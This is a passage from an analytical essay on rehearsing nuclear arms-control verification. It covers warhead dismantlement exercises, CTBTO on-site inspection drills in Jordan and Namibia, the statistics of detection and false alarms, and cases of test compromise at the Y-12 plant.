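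Britain could hold more realistic exercises with the United States, because a 1958 agreement allows the two countries to share secret information about nuclear weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the American weapons plants, described four major exercises in a joint report with Britain on their work from 2000 to 2015.

In 2002 American visitors toured Burghfield, a British weapons plant. Selected staff, briefed on what they could discuss, answered questions in their own words and revealed no secrets. The Pantex plant in Texas instead prepared scripted answers for a visit in 2006. The script was safer for the plant's secrets, but it made honest staff seem suspicious, and the visitors began to wonder whether they were talking to real plant workers.

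In 2008 Britain and the United States practised a chain of custody for two warheads at Burghfield. They did not use an information barrier, so a physicist from an American laboratory examined the readings instead. This was possible only because the 1958 agreement between the two countries covered the physicist. An inspector from Norway could not have looked at the same readings.

The largest exercise began in 2010 and ended with a visit to Burghfield in November 2011. *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) explains that Britain played Avalonia, which was giving up a warhead, and the United States played Tachonia, which sent the inspectors. The mock warhead contained real fissile material instead of cobalt, along with simulated explosives.

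The hosts dismantled the mock warhead in a "room within a room", an enclosure that hid the work from the inspectors. The inspectors relied on cameras, seals, tamper-indicating panels and radiation detectors around the enclosure's boundary. According to *The 'Room within a Room' Concept for Monitored Warhead Dismantlement*, the participants agreed that the approach was effective but that the individual technologies needed more work.

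The two teams disagreed about who should check the equipment. The inspectors considered authentication theirs alone to handle, and did not expect to explain why they wanted a particular test or had rejected a device. The hosts expected an equal say, partly because a badly handled check could lead the inspectors to wrongly conclude that Avalonia had not kept its promise.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, quoting Hauck and Russell, reports that the inspectors then found the hosts' requests for reasons "intrusive and controlling". When the inspectors rebuffed them, the hosts became less confident that the inspectors sincerely wanted to cooperate. Each side's attempt to protect itself made the other more suspicious.

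Both sides had a point. Inspectors who explain exactly what they are testing for show a dishonest host which kinds of tampering they would miss, but without any explanation an honest host cannot tell whether a test is necessary or a pretext for spying. The teams quarrelled even though they came from allied countries that shared nuclear secrets and had worked together on verification for a decade, so rivals would presumably find it harder to agree.

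Governments could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance which tests the inspectors must justify. If both countries were giving up warheads, each would have to accept the same rule when hosting inspections, which would discourage either from demanding too much as an inspector. But this would not help in a case like Torland and Luvania's, where only one side has weapons to inspect.

### Studying trust directly

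King's College London ran a series of role-plays with British and Norwegian institutions to study these human factors. *Exploring the Role of Trust in Verifying Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* (Allen, Bowen and colleagues, 2016) starts from the view that secrecy will make complete confidence in dismantlement very hard, if not impossible, to achieve. It examines what part trust plays when inspectors lack full information.

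Each simulation covered a specific part of the dismantlement process under tightly controlled conditions, which allows a better comparison than field exercises that differ in many ways. The participants came from Britain, the United States, Russia, Germany, South Africa and Egypt. This mix also helps because British and Norwegian officials who have worked together for years may trust each other unusually easily.

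The researchers collected qualitative data, which can show how people come to trust or distrust a host but not how often their judgment is right. Measuring their accuracy would require some hosts to deceive the inspectors and others to be honest, in cases that otherwise look alike. Norway and the United Kingdom had already noted the need for a way to measure confidence and trust, since players in their exercises could only describe them as high or low.

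### Was anyone trying to cheat?

| Exercise | Host | Inspectors | What they inspected | Orders to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burghfield, 2002 | Britain | United States | A weapons plant | None mentioned |
| Pantex, 2006 | United States | Britain | The route of warhead cores through a plant | None mentioned |
| Burghfield, 2008 | Britain | United States | Two warheads | None mentioned |
| Norway, 2008–2009 | Norway | Britain | A mock bomb with cobalt-60 | No |
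| Atomic Weapons Establishment, 2010 | Britain | Norway | A storage building and a container | No, but orders to put security first |
| Burghfield, 2010–2011 | Britain | United States | A mock warhead with real fissile material | None mentioned |

Cliff and colleagues state that nobody practised evasion during the two visits in Norway, and they contrast this with the American test of 1967. The other exercises also seem to have had honest hosts, so none of the exercises could show how often inspectors would detect cheating.

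Cliff and colleagues explain that the exercises were meant for trying out ideas and seeing which worked, not for winning or losing. One of Britain's important aims was to help states without nuclear weapons understand how complicated dismantlement is, and any workable procedures the teams came up with would be a bonus. In *Presentation on the UK–Norway Initiative on Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Verification*, Reistad, Burjan and colleagues (2009) gave the project the broader goal of developing technologies and methods for future treaties, and wanted to keep it scientific and technical.

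This is a reasonable defence of the exercises. In 2007 it was unclear whether Norway could take part in such work without breaking the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a planted violation would have done little to settle that question. Trying to trick each other might also have damaged a new partnership.

But the defence does not cover the two governments' conclusion that inspectors should be able to maintain a chain of custody "to a high degree of confidence" once the technology was mature. That conclusion is about resisting a cheat, and nobody had been trying to break the chain.

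The players noticed several moments when the host could have diverted material or fooled an instrument. Norway and the United Kingdom questioned whether a host would take the risk, since it could not have planned for these opportunities and was unlikely to get them again. This seems too optimistic, because a host that controls the building could arrange to be short of escorts, paint the walls so that seals peel off, or send an "uninformed" employee to pull on a door and see how the inspectors react. The inspectors felt they should have thought harder about threats before rushing to put up their seals.

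Britain and the United States came closer to a blind test in the laboratory. In June 2005, at an event called Rocky Ridge, their specialists measured objects without knowing what they were. The organisers then presented declarations about the objects, and the group decided whether its measurements agreed with each declaration, contradicted it or could not settle the matter. The group learned the ground truth only afterwards. The National Nuclear Security Administration's account of the event gives no score. The method could still be useful in a field exercise, especially because it let the specialists say they could not tell. Inspectors who must choose between "real" and "fake" may have to guess.

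### Later exercises, and looking for nothing

Larger groups of countries have since taken up the work, including the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV), whose members include states with and without nuclear weapons. The IPNDV's *Walkthrough Exercise Summary* reports that participants who went through the steps of a dismantlement concluded that multinational inspectors should be able to monitor one while protecting secrets, although tough challenges remained. Like a tabletop game, a walkthrough does not test the procedure against a host determined to cheat.

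In a 2022 exercise called NuDiVe, inspectors checked the dismantlement of a warhead from an invented country, Ipindovia. Organisers and participants spent thousands of hours on the exercise. The organisers published their methods and findings as fully as they could so that others could build on them. The American and British governments published less about many earlier trials. It is not clear whether Ipindovia's players had orders to cheat.

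The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) tried a different approach on 8 March 2023 at a former air defence site near Menzingen, Switzerland, where its inspectors had to confirm that a site held no nuclear weapons. *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (Podvig, 2023) describes a scenario in which countries agree to remove their nuclear weapons from storage sites at bases with aircraft or missiles that can carry them.

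He was thinking mainly of the shorter-range weapons that past treaties did not limit. The United States has about 230 of these, and Russia is thought to have about 1,800. Both countries normally store them separately from the aircraft and missiles, at a small number of known sites. Moving them further away would make a sudden attack or a misunderstanding in a crisis less likely.

Confirming that a store holds no warheads is easier than confirming dismantlement, because an empty store contains no warhead secrets. Inspectors also avoid the initialization problem because they don't have to recognise a genuine warhead. They can rule one out by showing that an object contains no nuclear material.

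*Ceci N'est Pas Une Bombe*, by Lepowsky, Kreutle and colleagues, describes how inspectors at Menzingen used neutron and gamma measurements to confirm that selected items were not nuclear. Some methods used an active source, which sends radiation into an object instead of relying on what the object emits. This makes it harder to hide nuclear material behind shielding.

The organisers also considered what a host might do before the inspectors arrive. Open Nuclear Network's *ONN Partners with UNIDIR on Menzingen Verification Experiment* describes how analysts used satellite images to check the host's diagram of the site and to make sure nobody removed anything while the inspectors were travelling. Planners of chemical weapons inspections posted people at the exits to deal with the same problem. Satellites can monitor a site before inspectors reach it, but a host that knows when they pass overhead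 may be able to move items between passes.

Podvig concluded that the experiment showed the approach was viable. It did show that the teams could carry out the procedures at a military site. But his summary doesn't mention a hidden weapon or a stand-in for one, and a site with nothing to hide should pass. Even a flawless inspection would not show whether the host had kept weapons elsewhere. Podvig accepts a similar limitation, since his proposal would not restrict the number of weapons in central storage and a country could later move them back.

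Russia ended inspections under New START, its last arms treaty with the United States, when it suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty was due to expire in 2026. *Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025) proposed that a country could instead prove its compliance on its own initiative, by following a detailed protocol and publishing open data, perhaps with independent observers present. The country could start without a rival's agreement, but it would choose the protocol and the evidence itself. Outsiders would therefore have good reason to ask whether anyone had tried to cheat the protocol before relying on it.

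## How is the search for a hidden nuclear test rehearsed?

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) rehearses inspections by inventing a country, staging signs of a secret nuclear explosion there and sending about 40 inspectors to investigate. In Jordan in 2014, the inspectors searched 1,000 square kilometres and settled on a quarry that seems to have been the right place. But the organisers had added radioactive gas to some of the samples, so the exercise did not show that inspectors would find gas from a real explosion.

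Unlike most of the chemical and warhead rehearsals, the Jordan exercise had a planted violation and a host that denied it. Rehearsals are also the only practice anyone can get, because the treaty is not yet in force. Governments adopted it in 1996 to ban all nuclear explosions, but it cannot take effect until 44 particular countries have ratified it. According to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), nine of them had not done so, including the United States and China. Russia ratified the treaty but revoked its ratification in 2023. President Trump has accused Russia and China of conducting tests, which both deny, but no government can yet ask the CTBTO to send inspectors.

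### What the inspectors may do

The CTBTO runs a network of stations that monitor for explosions and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. A member state that suspects a test can request an inspection, using data from the network or its own lawful intelligence. At least 30 of the 51 members of the Executive Council must vote for the inspection. Approval is much harder to get than under the Chemical Weapons Convention, where an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it.

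The table compares the treaty's limits, as the CTBTO (2013) summarised them in a brochure, with what happened in Jordan.

| | Treaty | Jordan, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Council's decision | Within 96 hours of the request | Part of the story, not played |
| Search area | Up to 1,000 km² | 1,000 km² |
| Inspectors | 40 | 40 |
| First period, with less intrusive methods | Up to 25 days | 10 days |
| Whole inspection | Up to 60 days, or 130 with an extension | About 30 days |
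| Techniques | 17 | 15 |

Inspectors start by looking for disturbed ground from the air and on foot, measuring radiation and listening for aftershocks. Later they can map small changes in gravity, which may reveal a cavity, and in the magnetic field, which may reveal pipes or cables. Drilling for a radioactive sample requires a separate vote. As in chemical inspections, the member states decide whether the treaty was violated.

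Inspectors have to hurry because the best evidence decays. Two of the gases they look for are xenon-133, which loses half its radioactivity every 5.24 days, and argon-37, which loses half every 35 days. After 25 days, about 4 percent of the xenon-133 and 61 percent of the argon-37 would be left. After 60 days, almost none of the xenon-133 and about 30 percent of the argon-37 would be left. An explosion deep underground may leak no gas, so finding none does not prove that the host country did not carry out a test.

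### A first attempt in Kazakhstan

The CTBTO held its first large exercise in September 2008 at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union had carried out 456 nuclear tests. In the scenario, a country called Fiducia accused its neighbour Arcania of a test on 22 August. Arcania claimed its last explosion had been in 1989. The Acronym Institute counted 185 people at the site, including about 50 from Kazakhstan who provided transport and other support. *Despatch 2 from the CTBT Integrated Field Exercise in Arcania* (Johnson, 2008) reported that bad weather delayed the helicopter flights but that teams still went out every day.

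According to a headline in the CTBTO's *Integrated Field Exercise 2008 concludes successfully*, the exercise ended "without evidence of nuclear explosion". It is unclear whether the scenario included an explosion, so this could be a correct finding or a missed detection. Reviewers of the exercise found that many parts of the inspection system still needed development, according to the *Report of On-Site Inspection Workshop-16*.

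Over the next few years, the CTBTO practised the weak parts separately. In Austria in 2012, it spent five days rehearsing the launch of an inspection, then a week rehearsing a team's arrival and departure. In Hungary in 2013, it rehearsed the search itself. This was sensible, because a muddle over customs papers can waste days of a field exercise that costs millions of dollars.

### Writing a secret explosion for Jordan

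The Jordan exercise began on 3 November 2014 and lasted five weeks. The fullest account is Mackby's *Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?* (2015). She was a technical observer at the exercise and had earlier been secretary of the treaty negotiations, so she knew the subject well but was not a detached critic.

In the story, the CTBTO's network recorded a magnitude 4 tremor in the country of Maridia at 5:54 a.m. on 28 October, and then detected xenon-133. Neighbouring Alluvia also detected xenon and requested an inspection, and Maridia expressed outrage.

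Senior experts from China, France, Germany, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States wrote the scenario, and several of them had worked on nuclear testing for many years. If one country had written the scenario alone, others could have suspected that country of making the explosion too easy to find or of giving its own inspectors hints. Ward Hawkins of Los Alamos National Laboratory chaired the group, which started in November 2012 and considered 150 possible locations.

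So many people wrote the scenario that it could also have leaked during the two years before the exercise, but Mackby reports that they kept it secret. Only the control team, whose members had worked on the scenario, knew it in advance.

If this is strictly true, the people who played Maridia did not know exactly what their own country had done, so they could not give the secret away or protect it very well. A guilty government would know from the first day which quarry to keep inspectors out of, but Maridia's players closed off the quarry only after they noticed that the inspectors were interested in it.

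The scenario writers also wanted the place that would best test the 15 techniques, and Hawkins wanted a scenario that let inspectors narrow the search logically. That is reasonable for a rehearsal, since people learn little from a search that makes no progress. A real violator, however, would pick a place where the techniques work badly.

Jordan has never had a nuclear test, so the organisers had to create the evidence. They set off three chemical explosions to produce seismic signals and injected radioactive gases into some of the inspectors' samples before the laboratory analysed them. The inspectors also received background data on the original tremor and the xenon at the monitoring stations, which were presumably invented.

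### From 1,000 square kilometres to a quarry

The inspectors brought 150 tonnes of equipment, in 431 pieces, and set up inflatable tents in a parking lot above the Dead Sea. They worked 12 to 14 hours a day on terrain that ranged from below sea level to mountains of about 1,850 metres. Rodents chewed through cables almost every day and destroyed some of the data.

Teams first photographed the whole area from helicopters and compared satellite images. They marked anything odd, such as a fresh landslide or a road that led nowhere, as a "polygon" on the map. By 20 November they had 29 polygons. They soon ruled out several in the south and focused on numbers 18 and 29.

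Polygon 18 looked suspicious. A short dirt road led past newly laid stones to a locked door in a hillside, and a pipe stuck out of the ground above. The inspectors sucked air from behind the door and began measuring gravity on the hill, point by point, to check for a tunnel underneath. The strongest evidence later came from polygon 29, so this site was probably a false lead, whether the organisers had planted it or just made use of what was there.

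Polygon 29 was in an old quarry. The inspectors noticed cracked buildings, freshly ploughed land, a pipe with wires coming out of it and a road improved since September. These signs justified a closer look but proved little, because an earthquake or an innocent owner could account for some of them.

Maridia had an innocent explanation for each piece of evidence. It said the tremor was an earthquake, which was plausible because three tectonic plates meet in the region, and that the xenon in the air came from a factory that made medical isotopes. When inspectors found radioactive iodine in the quarry, Maridia blamed a spill from a groundwater study. These explanations made the exercise much better because the inspectors had to find evidence that an honest country would struggle to explain, not just evidence that fitted a nuclear test.

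### How Maridia obstructed the search

The host's players mostly used the rules and ordinary bureaucracy to slow the inspectors down. They said some landowners did not want visitors. They also closed part of the quarry, citing security, under the treaty's managed access rules. According to Mackby, a state can put four square kilometres off limits. That area could cover the entire site of an explosion, since the places inspectors examine most closely are about the size of a football pitch.

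At polygon 18, an inspector was wiping a pipe to collect dust when its cap came off in his hand. Maridia's senior representative complained that inspectors must ask before they handle anything, demanded an explanation and threatened to ban the team from the site. The inspector said the hinge was broken. It was a small accident, but it would have given a host a very good excuse to remove a good inspector.

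The incident happened just as the team wanted to bring in two geoprobes, large machines that push holes up to about five metres into the ground. The representative replied that permission usually took three weeks. Xenon-133 falls to a sixteenth in that time, so a real host could let much of the evidence decay just by processing the paperwork slowly.

Maridia delayed the machines by only a few days, and they arrived on 26 November. It is unclear whether the inspectors won this argument or Maridia gave way because the exercise had to move on. Part of the control team's job was to make sure the exercise met its objectives, and the organisers would have learned little about the geoprobes if Maridia had kept them out.

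Maridia also had only about 25 people, fewer than a real state would use, and many of them did several jobs. But some were very well qualified. Charles Carrigan, who played a leading Maridian, was a physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which had developed the inspectors' system for sampling gas in soil. Someone like him would know that system's weaknesses, though he might also want it to succeed.

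### What they found and what they missed

At the quarry, the inspectors left tubes in the holes overnight to draw air into a large balloon, then compressed the air into a tank for the laboratory. By 2 December they had clearly detected xenon several times, and they eventually reported xenon-133, xenon-131m and argon-37 in the soil gas. The argon was weaker evidence, because a limestone quarry may have high levels naturally. Maridia had much more trouble explaining the xenon, since a distant factory could more easily account for xenon in the air than in the ground. An expert told Mackby that the gases could count as strong evidence of a nuclear explosion.

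The inspectors' performance seems to have been uneven. Experts at the exercise told Mackby that some team members had missed obvious signs, and that the team had taken too few samples and been slow to find the iodine in the quarry. Inspectors also underestimated travel times and considered places that the available data should have ruled out. A camera and some radiation detectors broke down, perhaps because staff had not tested them often enough in storage.

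The seismic results are hard to judge because Mackby does not say which of the organisers' three explosions the instruments should have detected. By 22 November the inspectors had recorded four local tremors, and they identified one as an explosion and at least one as a possible aftershock. A control team could easily publish a comparison of what the instruments should have detected with what the inspectors found, and this would be more useful than general praise.

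An outside evaluation team watched the exercise, interviewed participants and gave them questionnaires. Its main task was to assess how far the CTBTO had fixed the problems found in the 2008 exercise in Kazakhstan. John Walker, who led the team, gave a preliminary verdict in Inter Press Service's *Searching for Evidence of a Nuclear Test* (2014). He said that the exercise had been successful "on its own terms" and had clearly improved on the one in Kazakhstan. His verdict concerns readiness, because an exercise with only one simulated explosion cannot produce a meaningful detection rate.

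The CTBTO's head, Lassina Zerbo, went much further, claiming in *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully* (2014) that the exercise had shown it was "absolutely hopeless" to try to hide a nuclear explosion. One success cannot support this claim, especially at a site the organisers chose because it suited the inspectors' methods.

The exercise also did not measure false alarms. Maridia was guilty, and the inspectors may have guessed this because 150 tonnes of equipment had been shipped to Jordan. To test whether inspectors can recognise an honest country, the CTBTO would need to simulate an earthquake and a leak from a medical factory, with no explosion, and not tell the inspectors whether the country had cheated.

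### The gas that came from the control team

In a real inspection, the laboratory can identify radioactive gas only if the gas seeps up through the rock, the inspectors probe the right spot before it decays, and their equipment collects enough of it. In Jordan, the control team added the gas just before the laboratory analysis. The laboratory had to detect real radioactivity, which is a better test than giving the inspectors invented readings, but the exercise did not test seepage or collection under natural conditions.

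The control team therefore had to decide which samples should contain gas and how much. Presumably it chose samples taken in the right place. That still tests the inspectors' judgement, because a team that never went to the quarry would not have found the gas there. But the result depends on the control team's assumptions about how gas moves underground. If those assumptions are too generous, the inspectors will find a test that they would have missed in reality.

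After a real explosion, only about 2 percent of the xenon-133 would have remained when the geoprobes arrived 29 days later. Unless the control team reduced the dose to match, Maridia's stalling delayed the inspectors without depriving them of evidence, and the exercise would make stalling look less effective than it is.

The CTBTO can't set off a nuclear bomb to make an exercise realistic. Semipalatinsk had the remains of real tests, but they were decades old and could not supply fresh xenon. Organisers could partly solve this by releasing a harmless gas underground some weeks in advance and seeing whether inspectors could collect it. They could also publish their dose calculations so that outside scientists could judge whether the doses were realistic.

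### The exercise in Namibia

Mackby reports that the CTBTO spent $10 million on the Jordan exercise and that ten countries and the European Union contributed another $10 million in money and equipment. Kimball's *CTBTO Conducts Major Field Exercise* estimated the total at $10.3 million, including contributions in kind. Either way, the high cost helps explain why the next exercise came 12 years later.

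The CTBTO had planned to hold the exercise in Sri Lanka in 2025, and officials there were still preparing for it that January (Sri Lanka's Ministry of Defence, *Sri Lanka to Host Prominent International Nuclear-Test-Ban Exercise*, 2025). In November 2025, the CTBTO announced that Namibia would host it instead, from 10 October to 20 November 2026 (CTBTO, 2025). The reason for the change is unclear.

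The new exercise is similar in size to the one in Jordan. About 250 experts are taking part, with about 150 tonnes of equipment and a base in the coastal town of Swakopmund, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). The exercise costs 150 million Namibian dollars and the search area covers about 900 square kilometres, according to Hartman's *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (2026). As of early November 2026, the inspectors were still searching.

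An international group again wrote the scenario. Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, said in an interview, Chernenko's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, that the group had placed various pieces of physical evidence in the desert but no nuclear material. The inspectors can therefore find planted objects themselves, but they will probably depend on the control team again for any sign of radioactive gas.

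## How far do results against a staged cheater carry over to a real one?

A trick that repeatedly fools inspectors in an exercise would probably fool them under a treaty too. Detection rates carry over much less well, because they usually come from a few trials in which the inspectors expected cheating and the host had little time or money to prepare it. Organisers also stage far more cheating than is likely under a treaty, which makes the rates easy to misread.

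### What an accusation is worth

In the 1967 weapons test, inspectors with X-ray plates caught 62 percent of the fakes and wrongly called 5 percent of the real weapons fake. Each batch had eight fakes and ten real weapons. At those rates, inspectors would on average catch about five fakes per batch and wrongly flag one real weapon in every two batches, so about 91 percent of the items they flagged would be fakes.

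Now suppose that a country presents 100 weapons and only one is a fake. The same inspectors would make an average of 0.62 correct accusations and 4.95 false ones (5 percent of 99). Only about 11 percent of their accusations would be right, although they are exactly as good at the job as before. In general, if a fraction p of the objects are fake:

share of accusations that are right = (detection rate × p) ÷ (detection rate × p + false alarm rate × (1 − p))

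| Share of objects that are fake | Correct accusations per 100 objects | False accusations per 100 objects | Share of accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% (8 in 18, as in 1967) | 27.6 | 2.8 | 91% |
| 10% | 6.2 | 4.5 | 58% |
| 1% | 0.6 | 5.0 | 11% |
| 0.1% | 0.06 | 5.0 | 1% |

A government that took every accusation as proof could do a lot of damage. If an honest country presented 100 weapons, these inspectors would make about five false accusations, and almost certainly at least one.

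An accusation would still be a good reason to look again. If a second team independently accused the same object, the chance that it was a fake would rise from 11 percent to about 61 percent. The second team would need different evidence, because an X-ray plate that misled the first team could easily mislead the second.

Nobody can look up p the way doctors can look up how common a disease is, because cheating is a choice. A host might present one fake or fifty, depending on what it thinks the inspectors will do. Organisers should therefore publish both the detection rate and the false alarm rate, so that each government can do the calculation with its own estimate of p.

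### Inspectors who expect to find something

The two rates may change when cheating is rare. In the special uranium exercises of 1967, the host tampered with half of the samples. The inspectors had to state whether it had cheated, so they knew to look for it. An inspector who has checked 300 honest samples in a row may be less alert.

Psychologists have studied how rarity affects detection in visual search tasks, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Wolfe and his colleagues found that people missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Training does not seem to prevent this effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies in which radiologists and airport screeners were also susceptible to it.

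Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) explain in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that when targets are rare, people mostly keep their ability to tell them from other items but demand more evidence before reporting one. They therefore miss more targets but usually raise fewer false alarms. If inspectors behave the same way, the 1967 detection and false alarm rates are both too high for a treaty under which cheating is rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that the detection rate fell from 62 to 40 percent and the false alarm rate from 5 to 1 percent. If one item in 100 were fake, about 29 percent of accusations would be right instead of 11 percent, but inspectors would miss most of the fakes.

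Applying a standard correction to field results would be a mistake, however. The inspectors of 1967 spent an average of 25 minutes on each weapon, which is very different from glancing at one image after another. Feedback also matters. Caruso and colleagues describe several experiments in which the effect was stronger, or appeared only, when people learned after each decision whether they had been right. Treaty inspectors would rarely learn this. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people did the opposite and began to count borderline items as targets, which in an inspection would mean more false alarms.

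The best remedy is to hold some inspections with an honest host, without telling the inspectors which ones or how many. The inspectors then can't assume there is something to find, and the organisers can also measure the false alarm rate.

Keeping inspectors alert once a treaty is in force is harder. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven ways of improving the search for rare targets. The only one that worked was inserting short periods with frequent targets and feedback, and it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting extra targets was no better than having two people check each image. A second team of inspectors might therefore help as much as planted violations.

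### Tests that people want to pass

An exercise is a much worse guide to real inspections if the inspectors know exactly what the cheater will do than if they only expect cheating. The clearest evidence comes from guard drills at Y-12, the Oak Ridge plant that took part in the 1967 test. In these drills, the guards have to stop a mock attacker, whose role is like that of the cheating host in an inspection exercise.

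On 26 June 2003 the guards defended the plant in four test scenarios. Computer simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two, but they won all four, and the site manager became suspicious. The US Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) found that two members of the guard force had watched the simulations of all four scenarios the day before. The investigators called the results tainted and advised against relying on them.

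Guards also told the investigators about tricks going back to the mid-1980s. Managers had allegedly revealed which building and wall the attackers would choose, swapped in their best people and parked trucks where defenders could use them as cover. Some guards had disabled the laser equipment that registered when they were "shot", for example by putting the batteries in backwards. The investigators found this testimony credible but had no documents to support it, and the two employees accused of leaking information denied it.

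This was not a controlled comparison of blind and announced tests. The simulations may have been too pessimistic, and the two people who saw them said that seeing them had not affected what they did. But after watching the simulations, the investigators concluded that certain early events would reveal which attack was under way, so a guard who recognised those events would know where to go.

Wackenhut, the company that employed the guards, also helped plan the tests, and its fee depended partly on its performance. According to The Vindicator's *Probe finds guards cheated in nuke plant terrorism drills*, the company received $2.2 million in award fees and an "outstanding" rating for the period that included the June test. An agency that wants a treaty approved or rejected has a similar interest in the outcome of a trial inspection.

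The best remedy is to keep the people with a stake in the result away from the planning and scoring. The investigators recommended "firewalls" between planners and players. Wackenhut had already made it a rule to record where the guards were at a given moment and start the exercise from those positions, so that managers could not bring in extra people.

Rules for protecting a test do not help if people are careless with it. After a break-in at Y-12 in July 2012, the Department of Energy (DOE) set out to test the guards' knowledge and skills, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012). *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test* reports that officials emailed the test to the plant's main contractor, which forwarded it to the guards' employer. It reached the shift captains and their subordinates, who treated it as a training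 aid and said they had not noticed the heading, "Y-12 Protective Force Test Key".

### A small budget and a familiar opponent

The other main weakness of a staged cheater is that it usually cheats only part-time. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency counted only four man-years of work by the plants that played the host in 1967, including dismantling the weapons, helping the inspectors and cheating. Detailed planning began about seven months before the first inspection. A state could spend years on the cheating alone, so the exercise probably made some kinds of deception look easier to detect than they are.

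Organisers can reduce this problem by appointing a separate evasion team long before the exercise. The team should be free to test its ideas on practice inspectors and use only the best in the scored test. Organisers should also publish how much time and money the team spent, because a result such as "inspectors caught 60 percent of the fakes" means little without knowing how hard the team tried to fool them.

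It also matters that the two teams in 1967 worked for the same government. The inspectors' ten days of training included a refresher on American nuclear weapon design and on which features were secret, which no host would give to foreign inspectors. But a rival nuclear power could send its own weapon designers, and some of the American officers had less experience of weapons research than the organisers wanted, so it is hard to say whether foreigners would have done better or worse. Mixed teams from several countries, as in the Jordan exercise, are the best way to find out, although secrecy laws usually rule them out where real weapons are involved.

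Safety and production rules also limited what both sides could do. At Pantex, inspectors could not use flashbulbs near explosives, so their photographs were poor. That limit was realistic, because the same danger would exist under a treaty. But at Oak Ridge, some teams had to do their laboratory work out of sequence to fit the plant's schedule, which a treaty could avoid by giving inspections priority. The planners also ruled out deliberate harassment of the inspectors, which a real host might well try. The control team should list all such restrictions beforehand and note which would also apply in a real inspection. It can then move the parts of the exercise that suffer most from artificial limits to an idle building.

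### How many trials are enough?

The professional scientists who checked uranium samples at Oak Ridge detected none of 12 deceptions. Their true detection rate could still have been as high as about 22 percent, the upper limit at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, they would miss 12 in a row about 5 percent of the time (0.78¹²).

Even this upper limit assumes 12 independent trials, but the 12 deceptions apparently came from only four samples, each put through three analyses. If scientists who became suspicious of a sample would have questioned all three results, there were only four independent trials, and the upper limit rises to about 53 percent.

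Showing that inspectors are good takes many more trials. The table gives the number needed to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the detection rate is above a given level.

| Detection rate to show | Trials needed if inspectors catch every violation | Trials needed if they miss one |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 5 | 8 |
| Above 80% | 14 | 22 |
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 |
| Above 99% | 299 | 473 |

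The search for a nuclear test in Jordan cost at least $10 million and contained one simulated explosion. Repeating it 29 times would cost about $300 million. The drills at Y-12 cost $50,000 to $85,000 each, so 29 of them would cost at most about $2.5 million. Organisers can use a large exercise to find practical problems, and measure detection rates separately by repeating the cheaper steps many times. They would still have to check that the steps work together, since inspectors who read every instrument correctly may still point one at the wrong box.

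Small samples also make the earlier calculation about accusations less certain. The 1967 percentages for X-ray plates are consistent with 20 catches among 32 fakes and 2 false alarms among 40 real weapons. If so, the 95 percent confidence intervals are about 44 to 79 percent for the detection rate and about 0.6 to 17 percent for the false alarm rate. If one weapon in 100 were fake, the share of accusations that are correct could be anywhere from about 4 to 50 percent, even if the detection rate were exactly 62 percent. Both false alarms came from teams of four, so if the organisers had used only teams of two, they would have reported a false alarm rate of zero.

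If one weapon in 100 were fake, inspectors would need a false alarm rate of about 0.6 percent for half of their accusations to be right. To demonstrate that rate, they would have to inspect roughly 480 real weapons in a row without a false alarm. This is another reason to include honest hosts in exercises, since they are much cheaper to provide than good fakes.

Even trials on 3,000 more copies of the same four fakes would not have shown how inspectors would cope with an unfamiliar one.

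### When does a failed evasion prove anything?

There is a simple argument that the host's success in fooling inspectors proves a lot about what a real cheater could do, while its failure proves almost nothing. If a host with a small budget can fool inspectors, a state with a larger one presumably can too. But if the host fails, a state might still succeed with a better trick.

The uranium exercises of 1967 support the argument. According to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the host's tricks in the special exercises succeeded whenever its modified equipment worked. The few failures came from a faulty instrument and a careless remark, and a state could prevent most such mistakes by practising.

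A host who hides a violation once may have been lucky. Inspectors who detect 90 percent of violations still miss one in ten, so a single miss shows only that they are not perfect. Success is much more informative if the host can repeat it, or if nobody can name anything the inspectors could have noticed.

A staged host also has some advantages over a real one. It may know the inspectors' procedures in detail, and it loses little if they catch it. In 1967 the host corrected its mistakes and carried on. A real government may lose the treaty if inspectors catch it once, so it might never risk a trick that works 19 times out of 20.

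The exercise also tested only the deception in the laboratory, which is one part of a violation. Making uranium look 2 percent richer would let a host keep about 800 kilograms of a 40,000-kilogram transfer. But the host would have to deceive inspectors over batch after batch, keep every technician quiet and hide the spare uranium from foreign intelligence for years.

A staged cheater's failure can also be stronger evidence than the argument implies. If a well-funded team that has the inspectors' manual tries everything it can think of and still fails, that is decent evidence that the procedure is hard to beat. The evidence is better still if the host could not remove the sign that gave it away without giving up the violation. For example, a government cannot fit a tank in a container less than two metres long, however much it spends on concealment.

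When an evasion succeeds, the most useful response is to change the procedure and test it again. After 1967, the agency recommended that inspectors use their own laboratory, but it did not report testing whether this would have stopped the host.

### Do exercises help cheats?

A more basic objection is that governments should not practise cheating at all, because they may get better at it. The host of an exercise learns which of its tricks work. In a joint exercise with a rival, it may also see the equipment the rival's inspectors would use.

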